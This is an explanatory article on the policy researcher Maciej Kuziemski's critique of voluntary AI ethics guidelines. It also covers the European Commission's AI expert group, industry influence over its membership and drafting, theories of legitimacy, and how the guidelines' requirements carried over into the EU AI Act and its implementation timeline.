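# Maciej Kuziemski on the politics and legitimacy of European AI policymaking

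## Kuziemski's work and how the EU makes AI policy

Maciej Kuziemski is a Polish public policy researcher who writes about how governments regulate and use artificial intelligence (AI). His central argument is that closed groups of experts write voluntary ethics guidelines for AI, and that these guidelines then take the place of binding law and open political argument. Companies and public bodies promise to follow the guidelines, but no law obliges them to. Kuziemski directs part of his criticism at the European Union (EU), particularly its executive, the European Commission, which turned to an expert group for ethics guidelines in 2018 and did not propose a binding law, the AI Act, until 2021.

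The dispute is about legitimacy, meaning the grounds on which people affected by a decision can accept it as rightly made. It is also partly about timing, because a group that advises the Commission early can have more influence than its formal powers suggest.

### Career

Kuziemski came to AI from innovation policy. According to the Green European Journal's author page on him, he chaired the Coalition for Polish Innovation in 2016 and that July interviewed the political scientist Jan Zielonka, who told him that the EU in its present form was holding integration back. He earned a politics degree in Warsaw and a master's in public policy at Oxford. An August 2018 profile by Aspen Institute Central Europe also lists work on democracy assistance in Burma and advisory roles in the UK business department, the Polish prime minister's office and the European Parliament.

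By the spring of 2018 he was a policy fellow at the European University Institute, a graduate institute in Florence. He was then a doctoral researcher at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit, and spent 2018–19 as a visiting fellow in Harvard's programme on science, technology and society. That field studies how scientific and technical choices involve political ones, and it clearly influenced his columns. He later advised on the data programme of the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes policy discussions.

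According to the University of Haifa's profile of him, Kuziemski's doctoral project examined "sociotechnical imaginaries" of algorithms (roughly, people's shared ideas of what algorithms will do for society) and how these affect public administration in the United States and the United Kingdom. Because the project was not about the EU, his claims about EU policymaking should be judged on the arguments and evidence he gives for them, not on his doctoral work.

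### The writings

Kuziemski's published work on technology policy is small enough to list whole.

- *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence* (May 2017), a column for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers. Kuziemski argues that political choices will decide who benefits from AI, and that individuals should own the data they create.
- *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which the Gulf Times reprinted (May 2018), a column. He argues that governments should apply to AI the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to withhold protection from serious harm.
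- A policy brief by Kuziemski and Pałka (2019), *AI governance post-GDPR*. They argue that governing AI will in practice mean governing both algorithms and data, and they draw three recommendations from a policy discussion in June 2018, a month after the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) began to apply.
- A column by Kuziemski (2020), *The False Promise of “Ethical AI”*. He argues that voluntary ethics amounts to inaction and draws attention away from democratic control.
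- *AI governance in the public sector* (2020), a peer-reviewed article with Gianluca Misuraca. From cases in Canada, Poland and Finland, they argue that a government's duty to protect people from algorithms conflicts with its wish to save effort by using them.
- Two reports for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service: Mergel, Ulrich and colleagues (2022), *Scoping GovTech dynamics in the EU*, and Kuziemski, Mergel and colleagues (2022), *GovTech Practices in the EU*. Both argue that buying rules and the dominance of big suppliers keep small technology firms out of government.

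The columns are commentary, while the article and the JRC reports are research based on case studies and interviews. The 2019 brief falls somewhere between, since it summarises a conversation among policy people and adds recommendations.

Kuziemski makes his claims about EU expert groups in a few sentences of the 2020 column, supported by quotes from critics. His research is mostly about national administrations. He did not study who sat on the Commission's expert groups or what became of their advice, so testing those claims requires other people's evidence.

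### The 2017 column

In the first column, which Asia Times reprinted, Kuziemski writes that AI could lift the world's poorest billion people out of poverty or entrench injustice. He starts from the internet, which he considers a poor precedent because it created opportunities for ordinary people but larger ones for the rich and powerful. He cites researchers at the London School of Economics who found that educated people with high incomes gained most from being online.

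He then describes two ways to think badly about a new technology. One is to treat it as unlike anything before. His example is Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, to whom he attributes the view that technology has properties of its own which people should not "mess with". The other is to lean too hard on historical analogy, and here he names the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who expects present talk about technology to shape the technology that follows. Kuziemski wants a position between them. (By 2020 he had moved a good way from Schmidt's end. "AI exceptionalism", the idea that AI needs a set of standards unlike those for other technologies, had become one of his main targets.)

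Kuziemski's concrete proposal is that each person, rather than the major companies, should own the data that person creates, because AI systems learn from large records of human behaviour. He doesn't explain how this would work. For example, it's unclear whether the sender or the recipient of a message would own it. Nor does he discuss whether people would simply sell their data cheaply to the same companies. His sense of "democratizing" is also fairly thin, since it covers who owns and who benefits but not the role of parliaments or public consultations.

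The column is useful because comparing it with Kuziemski's later work suggests that he changed his mind. In 2017 he called the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies founded to develop good practice, a step in the right direction, along with a fund for research on AI ethics. But he complained that governments weren't involved enough. Three years later governments were involved, the Commission among them, and he thought the result was worse than useless. He may always have meant law by "government involvement", which would reconcile these two positions. But in the earlier column he also asks for an agreed vocabulary and a common framework, while in the later one he objects to the assumption that people already agree on values.

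### The 2022 reports on start-ups in government

GovTech is the practice of buying new digital products for public services from start-ups and other small firms instead of the few large contractors that governments usually use. Neither JRC report is mainly about AI, but both are relevant because they include Kuziemski's empirical work on European public administration, which he did as an independent expert in a team of four.

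Kuziemski and colleagues interviewed twelve people for the report on national programmes. Three ran national GovTech programmes, four advised on or led digital reform in government, and three ran accelerators that support young companies. The other two were the head of a procurement agency and a senior science ministry official. They found that most programmes had begun as experiments with budgets of less than a million euros a year, usually because one persistent person pushed for them. GovTech Polska, for instance, grew out of a finance ministry hackathon on tax evasion and became a department of twenty people in the Polish prime minister's office.

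The obstacles they describe are mostly about market power:

- Tenders run for years and ask bidders for turnover and credentials that start-ups don't have.
- New products have to fit on top of old systems, which favours whoever built those systems.
- Established suppliers buy promising competitors before they mature.
- Investors want growth, but a firm that sells to defence ministries has one possible customer per country, and selling abroad means learning another country's procurement practice.

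Kuziemski and colleagues also report that some governments lack the in-house skill to specify what they need, which gives existing contractors influence over the technical specification. This is a more mundane kind of corporate influence than the one in Kuziemski's columns, where companies capture the debate about values.

Most of the twelve interviewees worked in government, several described programmes they ran themselves, and none represented the people who receive public services. Mergel and colleagues acknowledge that such initiatives still have to prove themselves. The findings on procurement seem reliable enough as a description of insiders' complaints, but the lessons on what makes a programme succeed are weaker because they depend on insiders' own idea of success.

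The authorship is also ironic, because two years after criticising the Commission's reliance on experts, Kuziemski was an outside expert writing guidance that the Commission published. This doesn't refute his criticism, but it means he has experience of giving expert advice as well as writing about it.

### How an EU law comes about

Most EU laws, the AI Act included, go through what the treaties call the ordinary legislative procedure.

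1. The Commission drafts a proposal. With few exceptions only the Commission can do this. The European Parliament, the Council or a million citizens acting together can ask it for a proposal, and it can decline.
2. The proposal goes to the Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each works out the amendments it wants.
3. Negotiators for the two institutions usually meet in private, with the Commission present, to agree on one text. Brussels calls these meetings trilogues.
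4. The Parliament and the Council vote. The text becomes law only if both adopt it in the same form. If they can't agree, there is a second reading and then a conciliation committee, and if that fails too the proposal lapses.

Before step 1, Commission officials decide what the problem is, compare possible remedies in an impact assessment, and collect views, including through public consultations and expert groups. A public consultation is usually an online questionnaire, open to anyone for around twelve weeks. An expert group is a body the Commission sets up to advise it. Its members may be individuals acting in their own name, organisations such as companies and charities, or national authorities. The Commission lists these groups in a public register. It is free to ignore both the groups' advice and the consultation responses.

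People fight over seats even though nobody has to follow the advice, mainly because the first draft constrains later debate. It sets the definitions, the duties each party carries, and the options that everyone afterwards argues about. A member of Parliament can amend an existing article fairly easily, but to revive an option that officials dropped a year earlier, they must write the provision from scratch and build a majority for it. The treaties also give the Commission some added weight, because until the conciliation stage the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes, where a qualified majority would otherwise be enough.

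The Commission can also choose not to propose a law and instead publish guidelines or a recommendation, which are non-binding and need no vote in Parliament. Kuziemski's argument depends on this option. If voluntary guidelines replace a law, elected representatives never get to amend or reject anything, and the experts' text is final. If a law follows the guidelines, Parliament and the Council can amend or reject it, so the remaining complaint is about the delay and who framed the draft.

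Early access doesn't guarantee influence, though. The Parliament and the Council often rewrite proposals heavily, lobbyists try to change them throughout, and officials sometimes convene experts to lend respectability to a decision they have already made. Showing that an expert group shaped a law would require comparing its advice with the draft, and ideally with what officials had planned before consulting it.

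### Three tests of legitimacy

"Undemocratic" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may not rule out the others. Political scientists who study the EU usually separate them using Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy, to which Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy as a middle term. Kuziemski doesn't organise his argument this way, but the scheme helps sort the evidence about his arguments and those of his critics.

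*Input* is about who is heard. The membership list of an expert group shows how many seats went to companies and how many to unions or to groups that represent the people AI systems make decisions about. For a consultation, the evidence is who responded. Even a questionnaire that is open to everyone can underrepresent people such as benefit claimants, who, unlike trade associations, have no paid staff to fill it in.

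*Throughput* is about how fair and open the procedure is once people are in it. That includes whether the Commission published its criteria for choosing members, whether there are minutes, whether members disclosed who pays them, and whether officials explained why they took some advice and not the rest.

*Output* means how well the result serves people. For a rule on AI, this includes whether anyone can enforce it and whether people can get wrong decisions against them corrected. Output is the hardest test to apply because it requires some agreement about what a good result is, and because a law's effects take years to show.

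A group can do well on one test and badly on another. One made up largely of company employees might write rules that protect people well, which would mean poor input legitimacy but good output legitimacy. Schmidt thinks throughput doesn't trade off against the others in the same way, because a scrupulous procedure can't make up for leaving people out or for a useless result, while a secretive or biased one can discredit the whole process.

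Kuziemski's GovTech research uses "legitimacy" very differently from his 2020 column. Kuziemski and colleagues report that successful GovTech programmes "draw their legitimacy from direct political mandates" and are independent enough to go against the rules at times and put outcomes before process. That is an output standard, with elected politicians supplying the input at some distance. In the column, Kuziemski wants AI rules that have been "legitimated by democratic processes", which puts input and throughput first. Perhaps there is no contradiction, since choosing a software supplier is a smaller matter than deciding what the state may automate, and a team of four was describing what programme managers value. But the difference affects what could answer his criticism. If he objects that the wrong people wrote the Commission's guidelines, evidence that companies behaved better afterwards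 doesn't address the objection.

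## The case against voluntary AI ethics, and the rules proposed instead

Kuziemski made his fullest case against voluntary ethics in *The False Promise of "Ethical AI"*, a column Project Syndicate published at the start of 2020. According to AI Myths, a website about misconceptions of AI, ethics guidelines became prominent in policy debates in 2019 as a way to govern AI without stifling innovation, and critics began calling them a ruse to avoid regulation. Kuziemski goes further than many of those critics. He thinks voluntary ethics is weak, and that it also makes governments worse at regulating and keeps a political dispute out of public view.

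### The stalemate inside government

On Kuziemski's account, governments want to protect people from surveillance, discrimination and wrongful administrative decisions. They are also short of money, and algorithms could make public services and policing cheaper. Because neither aim outweighs the other, the debate gradually shifts from law towards voluntary standards.

He offers no evidence for this sequence, and it doesn't fit his own examples well. He names the European Commission and the US Department of Defense as champions of ethical AI. The Commission runs few welfare or policing systems, so savings on them are unlikely to be its main motive. The Department of Defense doesn't regulate the AI industry, so it had no law to delay. A simpler explanation, from Wagner (2018) in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, is that policymakers agree something must be done, can't work out what, and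 choose ethics because it is easy.

Kuziemski adds that the push for ethical AI revolves around "algorithmic fairness", the hope that engineers can correct for human prejudice by adjusting data and code. He objects that this treats political questions as technical ones. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti gives an example in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue by Green, McNealy and colleagues. If a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than Black people, engineers can fix the error rate, but someone still has to decide whether the police should use the system at all. This is a good objection to treating fairness as a technical exercise, but it applies to less of the ethics movement than Kuziemski implies, since many statements of principle also deal with accountability and human control.

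### What the principles leave out

Kuziemski calls the likely results "distracting, debilitating, and undemocratic". By distracting, he means that officials look for one set of good practices to apply everywhere when they should be looking at particular uses of AI. As an example of what experts produce when asked for such a set, he cites a review of AI principles from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, which identified eight recurring themes: safety, fairness, explainability, human control, privacy, promotion of human values, professional responsibility and accountability. Kuziemski notes that unequal power and the climate crisis are missing, and infers that the experts mostly talk to one another.

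Kuziemski seems to get the count wrong when he describes a review of around 50 "AI principles". Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, who wrote the review, analysed 36 documents, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in a comparison of several such reviews. He may have been counting the individual principles inside the documents. His argument doesn't depend on the number.

The inference is a bigger problem. A list of what most documents share leaves out whatever only some of them contain, so it can't show that nobody raised the climate. The Ethics Guidelines, which the AI HLEG had published the previous April, include societal and environmental well-being among their seven requirements. The AI HLEG also tells developers to take particular care where one side has more power or information, for example between employers and workers. This advice doesn't address the market power of large technology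 companies, which may be what Kuziemski means by "structural" power. He is still wrong about the climate, and only partly right about power, when it comes to the guidelines that matter most to his case against the Commission.

He could reply that mentioning the environment commits nobody to anything. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, a blunter version of the same case, points out that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. Munn also cites two studies of whether principles change what developers do:

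- McNamara and colleagues told software engineering students and professional developers to consider their profession's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference from a control group.
- Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All of them called ethics important, and all said that their development practices didn't take it into account.

These studies are small, but they support the view that principles do little by themselves. They don't show that governments would have passed laws sooner without the principles, and Kuziemski's claim that the principles are a distraction depends on that too.

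### Credibility and capacity

"Debilitating" here means weakening the public sector's own ability to regulate. As evidence, Kuziemski cites the criticism the Commission received after convening the AI HLEG, including from one of the group's members. He also cites the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which questioned whether "trustworthy AI" should be a goal when it was unclear who had the authority to define it. He concludes that the Commission may have undermined its credibility to lead on AI.

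But bad press about a guideline damages a regulator's credibility, not its capacity, which consists of its legal powers, staff, money and knowledge. A discredited institution might struggle to win support for a law, but the Commission proposed the AI Act the following year.

Kuziemski briefly sketches a better argument. If officials treat AI as a fresh start, they ignore decades of research on how technologies enter society, and so they regulate with less knowledge than they could have. Munn adds that money and people devoted to principles aren't available for more productive work, such as auditing. That would be a literal loss of capacity. Neither Kuziemski nor Munn gives figures for what governments spent on either kind of work, so it's hard to say how large the loss was.

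### AI exceptionalism

Kuziemski's argument that voluntary ethics is undemocratic depends on his criticism of AI exceptionalism, the idea that AI needs standards of its own. He says that companies have captured many universities and international bodies, which helped spread this idea. In his account, the discussion then moves from public arenas to closed groups of experts, who assume that everyone already agrees on values, so the public loses the chance to argue about them. Companies benefit because they appear responsible while regulation stays lax. Once officials have adopted the experts' standards, automated decisions look objective and affect people much as laws do, with little opportunity for redress.

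Kuziemski is most persuasive when he criticizes voluntary ethics for assuming that people agree on values. People disagree about whether a benefits agency should falsely accuse more claimants in order to catch more fraud, and the agency can't settle that by endorsing fairness, which almost nobody opposes.

Kuziemski reports that statements of principle converge on eight themes, but he denies that there is a consensus. These claims are compatible if the agreement is only among the people who write such statements, or only about words. Even those writers have different priorities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes another review, which found that companies mention privacy and security much less than other institutions do, and that governments mention accountability much less.

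The argument that exceptionalism leads to closed-door policymaking is weaker. Someone who believes that AI needs its own rules may well want a parliament to write them, and the AI Act is a law specifically about AI. Exceptionalism also doesn't always suit companies. Munn cites Ryan Calo's observation that people hail AI as revolutionary yet resist updating the law to manage it. Kuziemski would have done better to attack this inconsistency than the belief that AI is unusual.

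### Ethics washing

Critics often sum up the argument as "ethics washing". Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines it as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require substantive concessions. Because this definition includes a purpose, proving ethics washing requires evidence of what a company was trying to do, not just evidence that its principles had no effect.

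Some cases suggest that voluntary ethics does little to constrain companies. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and withdrew it about a week later, after 2,556 employees signed a petition against one of its members. Munn says the council could not have vetoed projects anyway. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

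But Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people from industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. So ethics washing is probably real but not a fair description of every company.

A company may also make a voluntary promise in good faith and still drop it when a competitor hasn't made one. American AI companies gave the Biden administration voluntary assurances in 2023, and these have largely "melted away", according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas. It links this especially to the appearance of the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025. If competition is the usual reason such promises fail, Kuziemski's preference for law holds up whatever executives intended.

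### How a right becomes a recommendation

Wagner, writing about the Commission two years before Kuziemski, explains more exactly how ethics could displace law. In 2018 the Commission announced that it would base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission didn't simply call for it to be implemented in digital technology. When officials restate a right in a voluntary guideline, companies can treat it as an aspiration, and nobody can go to court over a breach of the guideline. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but didn't say what would trigger it. Wagner concludes that companies would probably have to violate these "potential fundamental rights" often and publicly before the Commission acted.

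The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it mostly doesn't bind companies directly, so someone had to work out what it should mean for them. This partly answers Wagner's question, but it is at least as much a reason to write a law as to write guidelines.

Wagner is more hopeful than Kuziemski about ethics done properly, and lists six minimum conditions for it:

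- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake in the matter
- independent oversight from outside
- openness about why decisions were taken
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible reason for choosing those values over others
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, especially where they conflict

Several of these conditions overlap with the input and throughput tests of legitimacy. Wagner thought the Commission's guidelines hadn't met many of them, but in 2018 there was no final text to judge. Kuziemski had the final text but didn't check it against this list or any other. He dismissed ethical AI as "not an actionable policy goal".

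### What ethics can do for law

The best reply to Kuziemski comes from Bietti, although it wasn't written with him in mind. The first version, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020), dates from December 2019. "Ethics bashing" is Bietti's name for dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse the word "ethics". One form of it is treating ethics and law as alternatives. Bietti argues that they can't be, because legislators make moral judgements whenever they decide what to forbid, and judges make them when they interpret legislation.

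In the fuller version that Green and colleagues published, Bietti separates three reasons for objecting to surveillance. Each leads to a different policy, so legislators need to choose among them before drafting a law. If surveillance is wrong because people censor themselves and so develop less freely, some personalised services may be acceptable, provided that they empower people and everyone benefits. If it is wrong because it leads to discrimination and other harm to individuals, a law should aim to reduce those harms. If it is wrong because covert monitoring fails to treat people with equal respect, a ban or near-ban may be right.

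This reply applies to some of what Kuziemski writes. His own complaints about discrimination and missing redress are ethical ones, and he would need ethical arguments to say which rules should follow from them. But Bietti agrees with him about most company ethics. In-house ethicists rarely challenge their employer's business model. Bietti attributes IBM's June 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition to political pressure after George Floyd's death, not to IBM's internal ethics process. Bietti also says that morality requires effective laws and outside checks. So the reply works against a general contempt for ethics, but not against Kuziemski's narrower objection to voluntary frameworks that take the place of law.

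Guidelines can also help lawmakers in a more practical way, by developing into technical standards that a law can then require companies to meet. The CE mark on products sold in the EU works like this, often with the manufacturer certifying its own product. Defenders of guidelines therefore see the lack of penalties as a reason to add them. This is a fair answer to Munn, who calls principles useless, but a weaker one to Kuziemski, who fears that the penalties will never come.

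Law also has weaknesses. In the same special issue, Salomé Viljoen describes law as contested, much like ethics, and argues that it helped cause the technology industry's ethical crises. Companies can lobby parliaments as well as influence expert groups.

### Rules for particular uses

Kuziemski spends only a couple of paragraphs of the 2020 column on his alternative. He wants enforceable, context-specific rules that have gone through a democratic process. He also wants governments to enforce existing laws better and to learn from the adoption of earlier technologies. Civil society groups should be able to reopen the conflicts over values that experts have kept out of the discussion, and the people whom AI affects most should be included in it.

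He gives no example of such a rule. A rule for software that reads X-rays might require clinical trials, while one for software that flags benefit fraud might require notifying claimants and letting them appeal to a human official. Either would give a developer more specific guidance than a general principle of fairness does.

Rules for specific contexts needn't be strict, however. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also favours case-based regulation of specific applications, at least for generative models such as ChatGPT. AEI prefers this to broad rules partly because it thinks precaution can stifle innovation. AEI and Kuziemski would presumably write very different rules, so his formula doesn't settle how strict they should be.

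In their 2019 brief, Kuziemski and Pałka called the GDPR, the EU's existing data law, a comprehensive framework for the collection and use of information. It covers the design of algorithms much less fully, so enforcing it better would help more with data than with algorithms.

Enforcement has proved difficult even for data protection. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, argues that the GDPR's complicated enforcement arrangements lead to contradictory interpretations in different member states, and that companies halt projects as a result. Uneven enforcement can cause both the loss of innovation that worries Arnal and the loss of protection that worries Kuziemski. In June 2026 Cian O'Brien, a deputy commissioner at Ireland's data protection authority, was still urging regulators to apply the lessons of eight years of GDPR enforcement to the AI Act, as Figueiredo reported in *AI Act alignment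 will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says* (2026).

### The precautionary principle

Two years before the column on ethical AI, Kuziemski had a different proposal. In the 2018 column that the Gulf Times reprinted, he asks what governments should do when the facts about a technology are missing. His example is a comparison by MIT Technology Review of 19 major studies of job losses from automation, in which the forecasts ranged from 1.8 million jobs worldwide to 2 billion. The highest is more than a thousand times the lowest. (Forecasts for different years, or with different definitions of a lost job, would vary even if everyone agreed about the technology. Kuziemski doesn't say how much of the range comes from that.)

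He takes AI to be what the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz called a "post-normal" problem, in which facts are uncertain, people dispute values, the stakes are high and decisions can't wait. The precautionary principle is his way of acting anyway. He expects three benefits from it:

- Weaker voices would gain influence in a debate that corporate interests dominate.
- The burden of responsibility would shift to the creators of algorithms, partly through a requirement that they make automated decisions explainable.
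- Companies and governments would have to compare several options, which would draw attention to neglected issues such as environmental impact.

Drug regulation is an example of placing the burden of proof on companies. In the United States, according to AEI, a company has to test a new drug in the laboratory and on people before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. The regulator can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous.

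Kuziemski traces the precautionary principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, but he needs a stronger version than the one governments agreed there. The Rio text, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for "cost-effective" measures, and his summary omits both qualifications. The passage also doesn't move the burden of proof to developers. That idea comes from the Wingspread statement of the late 1990s, which puts the burden on whoever proposes a risky activity. The claim about weaker voices doesn't follow from either text, because the same few people could still write the rules about who has to prove what.

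The main objection to precaution is that it can itself do harm. Ethics Unwrapped summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" because it doesn't specify how much caution is enough. He also calls it "incoherent" because holding back a technology to prevent harm may also cause harm, which the principle doesn't require regulators to consider. With AI, the lost benefits could include faster vaccine development. Sunstein suspects that people like the principle because they feel losses more keenly than gains they never had.

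Kuziemski answers critics of the precautionary principle by saying that a lack of evidence of harm isn't evidence that there is no harm. This is true but doesn't address Sunstein's point that precautions can themselves cause harm. A better reply would use the requirement Kuziemski left out, that precautions be cost-effective, because it makes regulators consider what they give up by taking them. Most of what he asks for would give up fairly little compared with a ban, since a company that has to explain its software's decisions and consider alternatives can still sell the software. Sunstein's objection is much stronger against a rule that keeps a useful system off the market until its maker proves it safe, and Kuziemski never says whether he wants such a rule for any kind of AI.

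### From 2018 to 2020

Kuziemski doesn't mention the precautionary principle in the 2020 column. The two proposals are compatible, since regulators could use precaution to decide who has to supply evidence and context-specific rules to decide what evidence is enough. He makes much the same complaints in both years, that corporate interests dominate the debate and that policymakers neglect the environment.

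His view of who should fix this changed. In 2018 he praised the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and The Future Society at Harvard's Kennedy School for working in a participatory spirit, and urged other professional organisations and research centres to follow. The 2019 brief still offered recommendations to "global and local policymakers". By 2020 he was dismissing the idea that an "ostensibly diverse group of experts" could write global guidelines for AI.

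The IEEE produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, one of the many voluntary documents that Munn lists as part of the problem. Kuziemski might say that the IEEE's work was open in a way that the Commission's expert group was not, but in 2020 he doesn't explain whether broad participation would make such a document acceptable or whether only a legislature could do that.

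## Who shaped EU AI policy, and whether ethics delayed law

In spring 2018 the European Commission invited applications to join the AI HLEG, the expert group whose guidelines Kuziemski later criticised. The *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* set a deadline of 9 April and planned for up to 30 members. Officials promised to balance expertise and interests as far as possible, and said the group's work wouldn't bind the Commission to any follow-up.

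In the end the Commission appointed 52 people. They first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018 and split into two working groups, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. The European Commission lists four outputs:

- the Ethics Guidelines of April 2019, with seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI
- 33 policy and investment recommendations, from June 2019
- a checklist with which developers can assess their own systems, from July 2020
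- a paper applying the recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing, also from July 2020, when the group's mandate ended

### Who had a seat

People on a reserve list replaced members who left. In a written answer to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2022) gave the final membership as 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, and 10 from civil society and public bodies, of whom only six represented civil society. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 26 business representatives among 56 members, perhaps because it includes people who had left. The business share is 46% in both counts.

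Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told EUobserver that this was "not a democratic process at all" and that nobody knew the selection criteria. The call did in fact list criteria, including good English and experience in AI or a related field such as law, ethics or consumer protection, but these don't explain how officials arrived at this mix. ETUC got in only because a smaller union gave up its place.

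In its defence, the Commission says the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because it had to advise on investment as well as ethics. That justifies including companies, but not having nearly four industry members for each one from civil society. The Commission added 22 seats to its original plan and could have given them to anyone. EUobserver also reports that, according to internal documents, officials had planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. The group did badly on input legitimacy, which concerns who is heard. The AI Alliance, an online forum that grew to over 4,000 members, made up for this a little by letting members comment on the draft guidelines.

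The Commission was already making policy through closed groups before the AI debate. In 2014, ETUC and others were complaining that industry dominated its expert groups, according to Statewatch's *EU expert groups dominated by corporate interest, say NGOs*. This counts against Kuziemski's idea that AI exceptionalism moved the debate into such groups.

Industry may also have had influence beyond its own seats. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied any conflict of interest. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that funding can matter without changing anyone's opinion, because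 academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. A declaration of interests wouldn't correct for that. On the other hand, the digital rights group Access Now took money from technology companies and still pushed for bans.

### Inside the group

The best-known complaint comes from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher whom the group asked to work on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the EU should prohibit. His list included autonomous weapons and government social scoring, according to WIRED's *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021). Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. In the December 2018 draft, the red lines had become "critical concerns".

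Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, gives a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She attributes the change to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Neither Metzinger nor Pachl is neutral, but the draft's wording fits their accounts.

The group worked by consensus, but its rules allowed a simple majority vote if that failed, with dissenters attaching their reasons. Industry held fewer than half the seats, so it couldn't have won a vote alone. If Metzinger is right, the threat probably worked because the Commission hoped to collect voluntary commitments to the guidelines and would have had little use for them if companies had walked out.

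Industry didn't always get its way. When Google's representative suggested copying a passage from Google's own ethics guidelines, other members refused. The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, after Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum objected.

The record on throughput, meaning the fairness and openness of the procedure, is mixed. The Commission published its criteria and detailed minutes. It required members who sat in their own name to declare their interests, and says it checked the declarations. But it refused to show them to EUobserver, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot verify the check. It had also promised to appoint the chair on the group's recommendation. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), an official simply announced the appointment, though members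 may have agreed to it beforehand.

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, the legal scholar Michael Veale (2020) finds significant deficits in how the 33 recommendations frame the problem and in the expertise behind them. He also faults the group for not acknowledging who holds power over the infrastructure of the information economy. This last criticism supports Kuziemski's complaint about structural power better than the evidence Kuziemski gives, which is a list of themes common to many ethics documents.

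### Which requirements became law

The AI Act took over much of the Ethics Guidelines' content but applied it to far fewer systems. The guidelines covered all AI, while most of the corresponding duties in the Act cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applications or scoring exams.

| Requirement in the Ethics Guidelines | Closest duties in the AI Act | Left out or left to other law |
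|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 26) | Oversight of most other systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15) | Most other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of the data behind high-risk systems (Article 10) | Privacy, mostly a matter for the GDPR |
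| Transparency | Instructions for users of high-risk systems (Article 13); disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50) | A general duty to explain how AI works |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); some users must assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | A general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Most makers of general-purpose models must document energy use (Article 53) | Nearly everything else, which is voluntary |
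| Accountability | Record-keeping, quality management and fines (Articles 12, 17 and 99) | Compensation for people harmed |

EUobserver counts two of the seven requirements as missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. But the explanation it quotes covers only one requirement, environmental and social well-being, which was described as "too vague for a legal act". Recital 27 of the Act mentions all seven, still as "non-binding ethical principles".

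Red lines also returned in the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. Although Metzinger lost the argument over the guidelines, the AI HLEG called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals in its June 2019 recommendations. He lost on autonomous weapons, since the Act doesn't cover military systems.

### What applies in December 2026

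The high-risk duties, which account for most of the table, don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

- February 2025: the first eight prohibitions
- August 2025: duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which regulators have been able to enforce since August 2026
- August 2026: transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot
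- 2 December 2026: a ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the end of a grace period for labelling the output of older generative systems
- December 2027: duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring
- August 2028: duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products

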